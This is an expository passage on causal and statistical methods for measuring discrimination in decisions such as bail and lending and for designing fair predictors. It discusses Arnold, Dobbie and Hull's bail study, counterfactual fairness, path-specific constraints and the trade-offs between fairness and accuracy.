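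Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, replies that the test is informative without that assumption if one defines bias differently. Hull calls a judge unbiased if her decisions look as though she accurately predicted the outcome from race and some other information, then applied the same limit to everybody. Such a judge would have equal marginal risks in both groups, so a judge whose marginal risks differ does not meet this standard.

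Under Hull's definition, the judge who worries about jobs is racially biased, because she pursues an aim outside her mandate and the result differs by race. Canay and colleagues would call her unbiased. The two sides don't disagree about the mathematics, and which definition is useful depends on the official. Hull's definition suits an official whose only lawful aim is to prevent a particular outcome. An investigator who finds unequal marginal outcomes has good evidence that such an official predicts badly or has other aims, but needs more evidence to show that race changed the limit.

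### Outcomes that nobody observed

A court never learns what detained defendants would have done if released, just as the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Computer scientists call this the *selective labels problem*. An investigator therefore can't compare approval rates among people who would have repaid, because she can't identify all of them.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, found a way round the problem for New York City's bail judges. Let D = 1 if the judge releases a defendant, and let Y = 1 if the defendant would commit misconduct if released. Their estimand is

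Σ_y [P(D=1 | a0, Y=y) − P(D=1 | a1, Y=y)] P(Y=y)

This is the gap in release rates between white defendants (a0) and black defendants (a1) who would behave the same way, averaged over those who would and wouldn't commit misconduct. A positive number means judges release white defendants more often. Arnold and colleagues call this disparate impact. It includes every source of the gap, from hostility to neutral rules that happen to disadvantage one group.

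An invented judge with 100 defendants of each race shows how little information is missing.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 81 | 73 |
| Released and committed misconduct | 18 | 22 |
| Released and committed none | 63 | 51 |
| *Would commit misconduct if released* | *30* | *40* |
| Release rate among those who would | 60% | 55% |
| Release rate among those who would not | 90% | 85% |

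The court's records contain the first three rows but not the row in italics. Once the analyst knows the average risk in each group, they can calculate the last two rows. For example, 70 white defendants would have behaved, and the judge released 63 of them, or 90%. The raw eight-point gap then splits into five points between people who would have behaved alike and three points from the difference in risk.

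A judge who released everyone would reveal the missing averages, provided that her defendants were typical. No such judge exists, but New York assigns judges to shifts by a rotating calendar, so which judge a defendant meets is close to random among people whose hearings take place in the same court and period. Arnold and colleagues use this in four steps:

1. For each judge and race, calculate the release rate and the share of released defendants who commit misconduct, adjusting for court and time.
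2. For each race, plot the misconduct rates against the release rates, fit a line or curve through the judges, and extend it to a release rate of 100%. The value there estimates the group's average risk.
3. Use the two averages to calculate each judge's release rates among people who would behave alike, as in the table.
4. Average the gaps over all judges, weighted by their numbers of cases.

The study started with 1,458,056 arraignments between November 2008 and November 2013. After exclusions, which included cases that ended at the first hearing and courts with too few cases to compare, 595,186 cases and 268 judges remained. Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of black defendants, a gap of 7.2 percentage points, or 6.8 after adjusting for court and time.

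Under the most cautious of the three extrapolations, average misconduct risk is 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for black defendants. On those figures, 4.2 points of the 6.8-point gap, or 62%, are a disparity between people with the same potential for misconduct, and the other 2.6 points come from the difference in risk. The share is 79% under the other two extrapolations. By the most cautious estimate, about 87% of judges favoured white defendants.

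The extrapolation is the weakest step, but the finding of a gap doesn't depend much on it. Several judges had adjusted release rates close to 100%, so the curves don't have to extend far. With white risk at 34.6%, black risk would have to be 51.6% for the gap to disappear, which would nearly double the estimated difference in risk between the groups.

The 4.2-point gap doesn't identify its cause. Canay and colleagues object that it could come from dislike, bad predictions, attention to other consequences, or accurate use of race as evidence, and that each calls for a different remedy. Arnold and colleagues fit a further model of how judges decide, and find both racial bias and statistical discrimination. They think a plaintiff would probably need to show a gap of this kind to win a disparate-impact case, but that it may not be enough, since the plaintiff may also have to show that a less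 harmful rule would work as well. The federal route for such a claim against a court was Title VI, but the Department of Justice removed the Title VI disparate-impact rules in December 2025.

Hull notes that he, Arnold and Dobbie extended the approach to algorithms in 2021. An investigator can run a program on every past defendant, but the program would release some people whom judges detained, and nobody knows what those people would have done if released. She can use the same extrapolation to estimate the average risk of all defendants of each race and of those whom the program would release. From these estimates she can work out how often the program would release people of each race who would behave alike.

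### Adjusting for too much

Adjusting a comparison for too many factors can be as misleading as adjusting for too few. If the decision-maker had no good reason to use a factor, adjusting for it hides the harm done by using it, a problem researchers call *included-variable bias*. When Arnold and colleagues also adjusted for defendants' criminal records and charges, their estimate of 4.2 points fell by 0.7 points. Those 0.7 points are still a gap between people with the same potential for misconduct, and they disappear from the estimate only because they result from how judges used records and charges.

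The problem is worst with the program that replaced the lender's officers in an earlier example. That program ignores religion but marks down anyone who attended a type of school common among the minority. An analyst who adjusts for income, region and school type will find no gap, even if school type does not help predict repayment.

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, propose *risk-adjusted regression* as a remedy. It has three steps:

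1. Estimate, from everything on record, how likely each person is to have the outcome that the decision-maker cares about.
2. Compare decisions between groups, adjusting for that estimate and nothing else.
3. Test how far an unrecorded factor could change the result.

For the lender, the first step estimates the chance of repayment. This is 90% for applicants with a steady income and 70% for the rest, because neither region nor school helps to predict repayment once income is known. The table compares the possible adjustments.

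| What the analyst adjusts for | Gap in approval rates, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −24 |
| Income, region and school | 0 |
| Estimated chance of repayment | −16 |

Of the −16 points, ten come from the school rule and six from region. The adjustment removes the eight points that run through income, because income predicts repayment. A split by causal paths gives the same figures here, but someone must first decide whether income is an acceptable reason. Risk-adjusted regression replaces that judgment with repayment data, and counts each factor only as far as it predicts repayment.

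This method works only if the decision-maker has one clear, measurable aim, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge. The northern branch has less money to lend, which may be a legitimate reason to refuse more people there. But that reason is unrelated to repayment, so it does not count as a justification under this method.

The first step also has a selective labels problem, since the lender observes repayment only for people it approved. If its former officers approved applicants with good references but didn't record the references, approved applicants would be better risks than refused ones with the same file. The model would then overestimate how likely refused applicants were to repay, perhaps more in one group than in the other. This is why the third step matters. Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York and found that traditional tests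 of discrimination can be misleading.

The regulator has now built a predictor of Y, but she uses it only for measurement, to sort past applicants into comparable groups. She never uses it to decide applications, so it should be judged by how accurately it estimates repayment.

Comparing people with the same estimated risk can give a different answer from comparing people who would in fact behave the same way if released. A hypothetical judge estimates risk perfectly, releases everyone at 10% risk and detains everyone at 60%. Of 100 white defendants, 80 are at 10% and 20 are at 60%. Of 100 black defendants, 60 are at 10% and 40 are at 60%. Risk-adjusted regression finds no gap, because the judge treats people with the same risk identically. But 80 of the white defendants would have behaved if released, and she releases 72 of them, or 90%. Of the 70 black defendants who would have behaved,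 she releases 54, or 77%.

Arnold and colleagues would count that 13-point gap as part of the judge's disparate impact. It burdens black defendants who would have done nothing wrong, but she could not have known who they were. Much of New York's 4.2 points could have arisen the same way, so the figure is better evidence of unequal burdens than of judges applying a double standard.

### Discrimination carried over from earlier decisions

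A neutral rule can also pass on discrimination from somewhere else. If the police discriminate, for example, black applicants may have longer criminal records than equally qualified white applicants, and an employer who screens everyone's record in the same way will hire fewer black applicants. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025) distinguish *direct* discrimination, which comes from a decision-maker's response to group identity, from *systemic* discrimination, which enters a decision through discrimination in other decisions. Economists have mostly measured the direct kind.

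To measure both, they designed an *iterated audit*, which extends the correspondence study to multiple rounds of decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that employers hire 30% of white and 20% of black applicants with identical first résumés. Those who are hired can list the job on their next application. A second set of employers ignores race and hires 50% of applicants with experience and 20% of those without it.

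An ordinary correspondence study would send the second employers matched résumés and find no discrimination. An iterated audit sends résumés with the experience that the first round produced. The second employers then hire 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 20 = 29% of white applicants and 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 20 = 26% of black applicants, a three-point gap that is entirely systemic.

Bohren and colleagues showed in a field experiment how racial discrimination can accumulate over several rounds of hiring, partly because employers discriminated more against inexperienced applicants. Their second experiment showed how differences in the language of recommendation letters for men and women can turn into systemic discrimination in hiring for science and technology jobs.

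Whether the three points count as discrimination depends on when the investigator measures qualification. The applicants were equally able before the first round, so by that standard the second employers treated equally qualified people differently. But if experience makes people better at the job, the groups were no longer equally qualified when they applied again. The second employers could then defend their rule as a business necessity, but a policy-maker who wanted to close the gap would do better to start with the first employers.

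### When the recorded outcome is biased

These methods depend on Y, which critics say may itself be a product of discrimination. New York's records show whether the police rearrested someone, not whether the person committed a crime. Suppose 30% of released defendants of each race commit a crime, and the police catch 60% of the white offenders and 80% of the black offenders. The records will then show misconduct by 18% of white defendants and 24% of black defendants, although both groups offended at the same rate.

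An analyst who trusts those records will excuse too much of the gap in release rates. For the invented judge with 100 defendants of each race, the analysis attributed three of the eight percentage points to a difference in risk. If policing alone produced that apparent difference, the groups would be equally risky and all eight points would be disparate impact.

Arnold and colleagues accept that heavier policing of black neighbourhoods, or discrimination in housing and employment, may have produced the difference in measured risk. They hold those influences fixed to isolate what bail judges add, so a result of zero would not have shown that the whole system was free of discrimination. If the police are quicker to rearrest black defendants, the true figure for New York is probably higher than 4.2 points.

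One way to test the objection is to use an outcome that depends less on the police, such as missed hearings. Courts observe these directly, and New York law told judges to consider only the risk of a missed hearing when setting bail. Arnold and colleagues report that their main finding holds under other definitions of misconduct, including one that counts only missed hearings.

Errors in Y can mislead even if they have nothing to do with race. Canay and colleagues give the example of experienced offenders whose crimes go unsolved, so that they look safer in the records than they are. A judge who rightly detains more of them will seem to hold them to a stricter limit, which is enough to distort a comparison of marginal outcomes. Low and Pistaferri (2025), in *Outcome Tests and Screening Errors*, study applications for disability insurance and stress the value of independent data on each person's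 true condition. A survey of released defendants about offences the police missed would serve a similar purpose, if they answered honestly.

Repayment is easier to record than crime, but the lender can influence it. If the officers charged minority borrowers higher interest, some would default because of the larger payments, and the records would make minority borrowers look riskier. The regulator should check what interest each group paid before she accepts a difference in repayment as a reason for refusing minority borrowers more often.

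## Building a fair predictor with causal methods

The regulator used a predictor of repayment only to sort past applicants into comparable groups. The manager wants to use one to decide future applications, so she has to choose a fairness condition as well as a formula. Suppose again that 90% of the lender's applicants with a steady income would repay and 70% of the rest would, whatever their religion or region. Income alone then predicts repayment as well as anything in the records. But a score based on income would average 84% for the majority and 80% for the minority, because local employers prefer to hire from the majority. Some fairness conditions allow such a score, while others rule it out.

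### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a predictor fair if a person's prediction would have been the same had she belonged to another group. Let X stand for everything recorded about her except A, and let Ŷ(a) be the prediction under attribute a. The condition is

P[Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a] = P[Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a]

for every prediction y and every value a′. Both sides describe the same person. Her actual x and a narrow down her background factors, as they did for the refused applicant whose chance of approval was 32.5%. The left side then reruns the equations with her own attribute, and the right side reruns them with the other one.

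A predictor always meets this condition if it uses only variables that A doesn't cause. Changing A can alter only the variables downstream of it in the causal diagram, so the predictor's inputs and output stay the same. Under this rule, the manager could use region and U_W, the background factor behind income, but not income itself. A predictor that uses a variable A influences meets the condition only if all of A's influence on the prediction cancels out.

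Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to find permitted inputs, ordered from the weakest assumptions to the strongest. The designer can use only recorded variables that A doesn't influence, though there may be few or none. She can postulate a hidden cause, such as knowledge, and infer it from the recorded variables. Or she can assume that each recorded variable is a fixed function of its causes plus an error term, and use the error terms as inputs.

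The procedure has five steps:

1. Write down a causal model and fit it to the records.
2. For each past case, draw several values of the background factors U from their distribution given that person's x and a.
3. Make one copy of the case for each draw, keeping the recorded Y.
4. Choose the formula g that best predicts Y from U and from any recorded variables that A doesn't influence.
5. For a new applicant, draw values of U in the same way and report the average of g.

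In the lender's equation for income, people whose U_W is below 0.5 have a steady income whatever their religion, and 90% of them repay. People at 0.7 or above never have a steady income, and 70% of them repay. Between 0.5 and 0.7, only members of the majority have one, and 80% of this group repay because the two religions are equally common. These three percentages are the values of g. The manager can't observe U_W, so she reports averages of these values.

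| Applicant | Actual chance of repayment | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Minority, steady income | 90% | 90% |
| Minority, no steady income | 70% | 74% |
| Majority, steady income | 90% | 87% |
| Majority, no steady income | 70% | 70% |

A minority applicant without a steady income scores 74% because there is a 40% chance that she would have had one if she had belonged to the majority. Majority applicants with a steady income lose three points because two in seven of them have that income only because of the employers' preference. Both groups now have an average score of 82%.

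### Predicting law students' grades

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The survey records race, sex, entrance exam score (LSAT), earlier grade-point average (GPA) and first-year law school grade (Y). They believed that race and sex influence all three measures of performance, so no recorded variable qualified as an input. They fitted four predictors to 80% of the data and tested them on the remaining 20%. The table gives the root mean square error, which measures the typical size of a prediction error.

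| Predictor | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | LSAT, GPA, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | LSAT and GPA | 0.894 |
| Fair K | An inferred variable, "knowledge" | 0.929 |
| Fair Add | The parts of LSAT and GPA that race and sex don't predict | 0.918 |

Fair K assumes that a hidden variable, K, is independent of race and sex and influences LSAT, GPA and the first-year grade. Fair Add regresses LSAT and GPA on race and sex and uses the residuals. Fair K's error is 6% larger than the full model's, and Fair Add's is 5% larger. Fair Add does better because it makes a stronger assumption, which lets it extract more information from the records.

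To check the two ordinary predictors for fairness, the researchers assumed the causal model behind Fair K was correct and simulated the students' records with a different race or sex. The full model's predictions shifted when race changed, and the unaware model's shifted somewhat less. Neither model's predictions changed much when sex changed, because the fitted causal model contained only a weak link from sex to LSAT and GPA.

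This check depends on the causal model, so it can't show that the model is right. The model may be wrong because the survey covers enrolled students, whom law schools selected partly on LSAT and GPA. If the schools applied different standards to different groups, knowledge could differ by race among enrolled students even if it didn't in the general population. K would then not be independent of race, and a predictor that relied on it would not be fair in the intended sense.

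### One test score, two tasks

Suppose another lender gives every applicant a test and approves anyone who scores 70 or more. The score is

X = 60 + 10A + U

In this example, A is 1 for the majority and 0 for the minority, the reverse of the earlier coding, and the groups are equally large. The majority's ten-point advantage comes from better schools. U covers everything else that affects the score and is uniformly distributed between −20 and 20 in both groups. A majority applicant with a U of 5 and a minority applicant with a U of 15 both score 75.

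A regulator measures discrimination in the lender's rule, which is D = 1 if X ≥ 70. The rule doesn't use religion, so changing either applicant's religion while holding her score at 75 doesn't change the decision, and the direct effect is zero. The lender still approves 50% of the majority and 25% of the minority, and the whole gap is an indirect effect through the score. The majority applicant would have scored 65 as a member of the minority, and the lender would have refused her. The minority applicant would have scored 85 as a member of the majority, and the lender would still have approved her.

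Suppose a designer wants to predict repayment, and someone who scores X repays with a probability of X%. Both applicants scored 75, so each has a 75% chance of repaying. The designer computes U = X − 60 − 10A, which is 5 for the majority applicant and 15 for the minority applicant, and fits a model to predict repayment from U. People with a given U repay (65 + U)% of the time on average, so the model predicts 70% for the majority applicant and 80% for the minority applicant. This counterfactually fair predictor therefore ranks one applicant above the other, even though they have the same score and the same chance of repaying.

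The old rule approved 37.5% of all applicants. To approve the same share with the new predictor, the lender would accept anyone whose U is at least 5, which means a score of at least 75 for the majority and 65 for the minority. The formula uses religion as an input to cancel religion's influence on the score. The old rule treated applicants with the same score alike, but a court might consider the new, separate cutoffs disparate treatment.

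The designer needed to know the equation for the score but not the one for repayment. Loftus and colleagues leave out the repayment equation because nobody knows Y when the prediction is made, and the records of who repaid are enough for training. The regulator, by contrast, studies the equation for D. If the lender had secretly required a score of 72 from minority applicants, the designer would still get the same formula from the same repayment records, but the regulator would find a direct effect.

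The two tasks also use different evidence about a person. Kusner and colleagues discuss an older measure, the *probability of sufficiency*:

P[Ŷ(a′) ≠ y | X = x, A = a, Ŷ = y]

Here Ŷ is the existing decision, and the measure conditions on its outcome. The 32.5% for the refused minority applicant is an example, because the calculation used her refusal as evidence about the other factors that influenced the officer. Without that evidence the figure would be 46%. Kusner and colleagues consider the measure useful for assessing an existing process but unsuited to designing a predictor, because a predictor that doesn't exist yet has made no decisions to condition on.

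### The dispute over demographic parity

*Demographic parity* requires predictions to have the same distribution in both groups, and checking it doesn't require a causal model. The designer's rule for the test score satisfies demographic parity because it approves 37.5% of each group. In 2023, Lucas Rosenblatt and R. Teal Witter argued that counterfactual fairness is basically demographic parity. Ricardo Silva, who helped develop counterfactual fairness, replied in 2024 that the two are not equivalent.

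Kusner and colleagues had already proved that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity under two conditions. A and X must determine the background factors that the predictor uses, and any recorded variables it uses must be independent of A given those factors. Both conditions hold for the test score, but either can fail in other cases.

The original lender's records provide an example of each failure. Religion doesn't cause region, so a score that used only region would be counterfactually fair, yet 80% of the minority and 20% of the majority would receive the northern score. The scores from the five-step procedure fail in the other way, because income gives only a range for U_W. The two groups have the same average score, but a cut-off of 72% would approve every minority applicant and only 70% of the majority. Demographic parity doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness either,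 since the coin-tossing lender satisfies only the former.

Silva is right that the conditions differ, but the difference can be small in practice. Kusner and colleagues expect designers to treat the causes of a protected attribute as protected too, which would rule out the score that uses region. If the causal model consists of a group average plus an error term, as in Fair Add, the method amounts to comparing each person with her group's average. An analyst could make the same comparison without mentioning causes, so the causal model gives a reason for the adjustment but doesn't change anyone's score.

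### Constraints on proxies

Setting a person's race or religion to another value is hard to interpret, so Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, intervene on a *proxy* instead. A proxy, P, is something that the attribute influences and that should not affect the prediction, such as a name. Their condition is

P(Ŷ | do(P = p)) = P(Ŷ | do(P = p′))

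for all values p and p′. Suppose P is 1 for people who attended a minority school, and that these schools leave their pupils eight points worse off on the test. Deleting P from the formula wouldn't help, because the test score would still carry the penalty. The designer can use X + 8P, which gives the eight points back. In general, if P changes X by β, the formula X − βP satisfies the condition.

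Any other influence of religion on the score remains. Kilbertus and colleagues call this the benevolent viewpoint, under which every path from the attribute to the prediction is acceptable unless it runs through a proxy. Under the skeptical viewpoint, a path is acceptable only if it runs through a *resolving variable*, meaning a variable whose link with the attribute people accept as fair, such as choice of department at Berkeley. A designer who takes the skeptical view usually needs A as an input to subtract its unwanted influence. Without A, she may have to drop X entirely, which also removes the part of its influence she considers fair.

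The simple formula assumes that the diagram is right and that the proxy's effect is linear and additive. The designer also needs a better source for β than a regression of X on P, because religion influences both variables and would distort the estimate. Kilbertus and colleagues report no experiments. Loftus and colleagues object that a group-level condition would not rule out a predictor that behaves like the coin-tossing lender.

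### Constraints on chosen paths

A designer who accepts some paths and rejects others can constrain the rejected ones directly. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, look for a "fair world", the distribution closest to the real one in which the effect of A on Y along unfair paths lies between two bounds. They fit the model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the data most probable, subject to

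ε_l ≤ estimated unfair effect ≤ ε_u

New applicants come from the real world, so the designer can't simply enter their records into a formula fitted to the fair world. Nabi and Shpitser instead average over every variable whose equation the constraint may have changed. If that includes income, the manager must ignore the applicant's actual income and average over the incomes that people like her would have in the fair world. A follow-up, *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019), describes new cases as a key difficulty for this approach.

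They tested the method on the COMPAS data from Broward County, using records of black and white defendants. They treated the path from race through prior convictions to reoffending as fair and the direct path as unfair. In the unconstrained model, changing a defendant's race from white to black multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. They then constrained the model to keep this odds ratio between 0.95 and 1.05.

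| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 67.8% |
| Direct effect constrained | 66.4% |
| Race removed | 64.0% |

The constraint cost 1.4 percentage points of accuracy, and simply deleting race cost 3.8.

The ratio of 1.3 describes recorded reoffending (Y), not a decision. In a separate analysis, Nabi and Shpitser tried to measure the bias of the COMPAS score and found a direct effect of 2.1 on the same scale. They lacked the company's formula and some of its inputs, so they approximated the score, and the missing inputs could account for some of that effect.

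The method also fails if the unfair effect can't be calculated from the records, for example because a hidden factor influences both income and repayment. Nabi and Shpitser reject changing the diagram just to make the calculation possible. They suggest measuring the hidden factor, or constraining a wider set of paths whose combined effect can be calculated from the records. The wider constraint limits the unfair effect only if all the paths in the set have effects in the same direction.

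Loftus and colleagues object that a constrained likelihood has no clear relation to predictive accuracy. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) keeps similar constraints but minimises prediction error rather than maximising the likelihood.

Silvia Chiappa and Thomas Gillam proposed a more direct correction in 2018. As Loftus and colleagues summarise its simplest form, the designer predicts Y from everything available and subtracts the unfair effect:

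Ŷ = E[Y | all other variables] − unfair effect

In the test-score example, with the minority as the baseline, this takes ten points off every majority applicant's prediction. Of the applicants who scored 75, those in the majority now receive 65% and those in the minority 75%, so they rank in the same order as under counterfactual fairness. But the average prediction is now 60%, while 65% of applicants repay. Loftus and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious in what sense such a predictor is the best available. The predictor also depends on a correct estimate of the unfair effect.

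In Loftus and colleagues' own version, the formula's inputs include what each person's record would have been under every value of the attribute. Suppose the designer accepts religion's influence on income but not its separate influence on the test score. She leaves each applicant's income as it is and computes the score the applicant would have had in each group. The majority applicant who scored 75 would have scored 65 in the minority, which gives the pair (65, 75). The minority applicant who scored 75 would have scored 85 in the majority, which gives (75, 85). An applicant's pair would be the same whichever religion the applicant had, so any formula whose inputs are the pair and income meets the path-specific condition.

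This lets the designer use more information than the error terms alone provide, and she can use any standard prediction method to choose the formula. But it relies on the strongest assumptions of the methods described here, because she needs an explicit equation for the test score. A mistake in that equation would give each applicant a wrong counterfactual score.

### The Fair Prediction Theorem

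Many designers avoid causal models and require only that both groups have the same average prediction. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that this almost never removes the causal effects. In their *Fair Prediction Theorem*, every variable except the attribute is a linear function of its causes, with coefficients drawn at random between −1 and 1. The designer picks the linear formula with the smallest squared error among those that give both groups the same average. The probability that the direct, indirect and spurious effects on the prediction are all zero is then zero. For any number of variables, there is also some tolerance ε such that all three effects are within ε of zero in at most a quarter of the models.

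Requiring equal average scores is only one constraint, so it can't fix the sizes of three separate effects. Suppose a score puts the minority eight points behind through income and six points behind through region. Adding 14 points to every minority applicant's score makes the averages equal, but it does so by adding a direct effect that offsets the other two, and all three remain.

Plečko and Bareinboim tested three standard methods on the COMPAS data. One reweights the training records, another constrains the learning algorithm, and the third adjusts the predictions afterwards. All three greatly reduced the total disparity, but they did not reliably reduce the separate effects to zero. The theorem gives no value for ε, so it can't be used to predict how large the remaining effects will be.

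Making the attribute independent of everything else in the training records doesn't guarantee fairness either. In one of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, an employer transforms test scores and hiring decisions together so that they have the same joint distribution for men and women. An indirect effect of −12.5 percentage points remains, because the joint transformation creates a new link between the scores and the unobserved factors behind the hiring decisions. Plečko and Bareinboim avoid this by transforming the variables one at a time, in causal order.

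They also prove that a designer can remove the direct, indirect and spurious effects while training the predictor. She calculates each effect from the records and minimises squared error under separate constraints that set them to zero. If business necessity justifies one of these effects, she can leave out its constraint. The guarantee holds only if the causal diagram is right, an assumption that designers who equalise averages had hoped to avoid.

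### Policies that are worse for everyone

A predictor can meet a causal condition exactly and still lead to bad decisions. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, study a hypothetical college that sees each applicant's race and test score and has a limited number of places. Race influences education, which influences both academic preparation and the test score. People with a say in admissions value each admitted student by

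P(graduates if admitted) + λ × (1 if from the underrepresented group, 0 otherwise)

They can disagree about λ, the weight on diversity, as long as it isn't negative. A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if some other policy that fits within the same number of places is better for all of them.

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants and computed the best policy under each of several causal fairness conditions. In every case, another policy would have admitted more students from the underrepresented group and produced more graduates. They proved that such a policy exists for almost every distribution of applicants under most of these conditions, including counterfactual and path-specific fairness.

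In the simulation, the best counterfactually fair policy was a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance. The original lender's model leads to the same result. Suppose the lender's approval rule uses only religion and steady income. Counterfactual fairness requires each applicant's chance of approval to equal her average chance had she belonged to the other group, which has these consequences:

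1. A minority applicant with a steady income would also have one as a member of the majority. Minority and majority applicants with steady incomes must therefore have the same chance, c.
2. A majority applicant with a steady income would have had no steady income as a member of the minority with probability 2/7. Her average chance in that group equals c only if minority applicants without a steady income also have chance c.
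3. A majority applicant without a steady income would not have had one as a member of the minority either, so her chance is c too.

Everybody has the same chance. The rule could still favour one region, because religion doesn't influence region, but it couldn't use income. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that adding age to their admissions example would similarly lead the college to select on age alone.

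Admitting students by lottery can reduce the number who graduate. Suppose 100 majority and 100 minority applicants apply for 100 places, and that strong applicants graduate 90% of the time and the others 30%. Sixty of the majority applicants and 40 of the minority applicants are strong. A lottery would admit about 50 minority students and produce about 60 graduates. The college could instead admit all 40 strong minority applicants, 11 other minority applicants and 49 strong majority applicants. That gives 51 minority students and about 83 graduates.

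The test-score example does not require a lottery because religion changes every score by exactly ten points. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge this exception, in which setting the bar ten points higher for the favoured group satisfies the condition. They expect such uniform effects to be rare, and better schools seem unlikely to raise every pupil's score by the same amount.

The five-step procedure does not escape this limit, even though it gave the lender's applicants four different scores. Only the hidden quantity g is counterfactually fair, not the averages that the manager reports. A minority applicant without a steady income receives 74%, but she would have received about 77% on average as a member of the majority. A lender that wants its actual scores to meet the condition must still ignore income.

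The result about worse policies assumes that people judge a policy by which applicants it admits and which of them graduate. Someone who thinks an applicant has a right not to lose a place because of race could accept fewer graduates and less diversity to protect that right. But designers often justify these conditions as a way to help disadvantaged groups, and the result is a strong objection to that justification.

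### The accuracy cost of each blocked path

Blocking a path makes a predictor less accurate if that path helps to predict Y. In the test-score example, better schooling did go with better repayment, so the fair predictions were five points too low for the majority and five points too high for the minority. If the ten points had instead reflected only practice with the test, and repayment had depended on U alone, the fair predictor would have been the most accurate one.

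Kusner and colleagues describe a similar case. Members of one race prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, while aggressive drivers of every race also prefer red cars. An insurer that predicts accidents from car colour alone overcharges members of that race. In a linear model, adding race to the regression cancels its influence on colour, so the predictions reflect only aggressiveness and become fairer and more accurate.

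If several paths help to predict Y, the accuracy lost by removing all of them isn't simply the sum of the accuracy lost by removing each one. Suppose relatives help borrowers from the religious majority, which raises their chance of repaying by six percentage points at any given test score. The designer can replace either influence of religion, or both, with its average across the two groups.

| Influence removed | Error in each prediction, in points | Average squared error |
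|---|---|---|
| Relatives' help (direct) | 3 | 9 |
| Advantage on the test (indirect) | 5 | 25 |
| Both | 8 | 64 |

Removing both influences produces a larger average squared error than the other two rows combined, because the two errors have the same sign. If relatives helped minority borrowers instead, the errors would partly cancel. Removing both would then leave an error of two points and an average squared error of 4, which is less than the average squared error from removing either alone.

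Plečko and Bareinboim (2025) divide the total loss of accuracy among the blocked paths and compare each path's share with the reduction in disparity from blocking it. These comparisons could help a plaintiff in a disparate-impact case. If blocking a path removes much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, the lender will find it hard to defend that path as a business necessity.

How much the lost accuracy matters also depends on how trustworthy the recorded Y is. In another example from Kusner and colleagues, a city predicts crime from arrest records. A fair predictor would match those records less closely, but some of the accuracy it loses is only accuracy in predicting where the police patrol.

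## Using one task's methods or results for the other

When the regulator or the manager borrows the other's work, the answers are often wrong, but an analyst can check for most of the mistakes. The manager could take a finding about the officers as proof that a score is fair. The regulator, who can't rerun ten years of decisions, could test a model of the officers instead.

### Giving a predictor the diagram of what it predicts

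Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, object to taking a diagram of how an outcome Y arises and replacing Y with its prediction Ŷ while keeping the same arrows. In their basketball example, a player's gender influences height, height influences position on the court, and position influences points scored in a season. If a regression predicts points from all three, arrows run into Ŷ from gender, height and position, although only position has an arrow into Y. The prediction would follow the original chain only if the programmer simulated each step, which requires the equations as well as the arrows.

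The same thing can happen at the lender, where repayment depends only on steady income. Suppose the consultant can't verify incomes and fits a score to religion and region alone. The score is 84% for majority applicants and 80% for minority applicants. Changing the religion on a form changes the score by four points, so religion has a direct effect on the score Ŷ but none on repayment Y. An auditor who reused the repayment diagram for the score would attribute the four points to income, which the score doesn't use.

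Tang and colleagues find variants of this mistake in well-known work, including the papers by Kusner and colleagues and Kilbertus and colleagues. Their criticism applies to an auditor who examines someone else's score without knowing how it works, but it is too strong for a designer, who writes the formula for Ŷ and can draw the causal diagram to match. Even with the right diagram for Ŷ, an auditor learns only about the formula. Tang and colleagues therefore rewrite several causal fairness conditions with Y in place of Ŷ to detect discrimination in existing data. Y can be a past decision, such as a music school's admissions.

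Some definitions make it easy to confuse the two tasks. Khademi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, call a decision function h fair on average if E[Y(a) − Y(a′)] = 0. The formula contains the recorded outcome Y but not h, so it describes h only if h produced the recorded outcomes.

Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, show that a prediction can be fair when the outcome it predicts is unfair, and vice versa. In one example, social class unfairly influences schooling, and both schooling and work ethic influence job prospects. A prediction of job prospects from work ethic alone doesn't depend on class, although the prospects themselves do. In another, gender influences arrogance, which nobody considers an injustice, but employers unjustifiably prefer arrogant people as leaders. Predicting arrogance from leadership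 positions therefore gives a prediction that is unfair by gender, even though arrogance itself is not.

Plecko and Bareinboim prove that a score has the same direct, indirect and spurious effects as the variable it predicts if it meets three conditions. It must be the best possible predictor by squared error, use the attribute and all the common causes and intermediate variables, and fit their standard fairness model, which rules out most hidden factors. The consultant's score does not meet these conditions because it omits income. When a score does not meet them, an auditor should give Ŷ its own place in the diagram, with one arrow from each input, and test those arrows by changing the inputs.

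### Testing an imitation of the decision-maker

If the lender's program makes the decisions, a regulator can change the religion on a file and see how the program responds. She can't run that test on loan officers who have left. She might train a model on their past decisions and test it instead, but she would be testing a model that didn't make those decisions.

The test fails completely if the model leaves out religion, because even the best possible model of approvals from income and region would weight those factors differently than the officers do.

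| | Officers | Model without religion |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of belonging to the minority, all else equal | −10 | 0 |
| Effect of growing up in the north | −10 | about −16 |
| Effect of a steady income | +40 | about +41 |
| Total disparity | −24 | about −18 |

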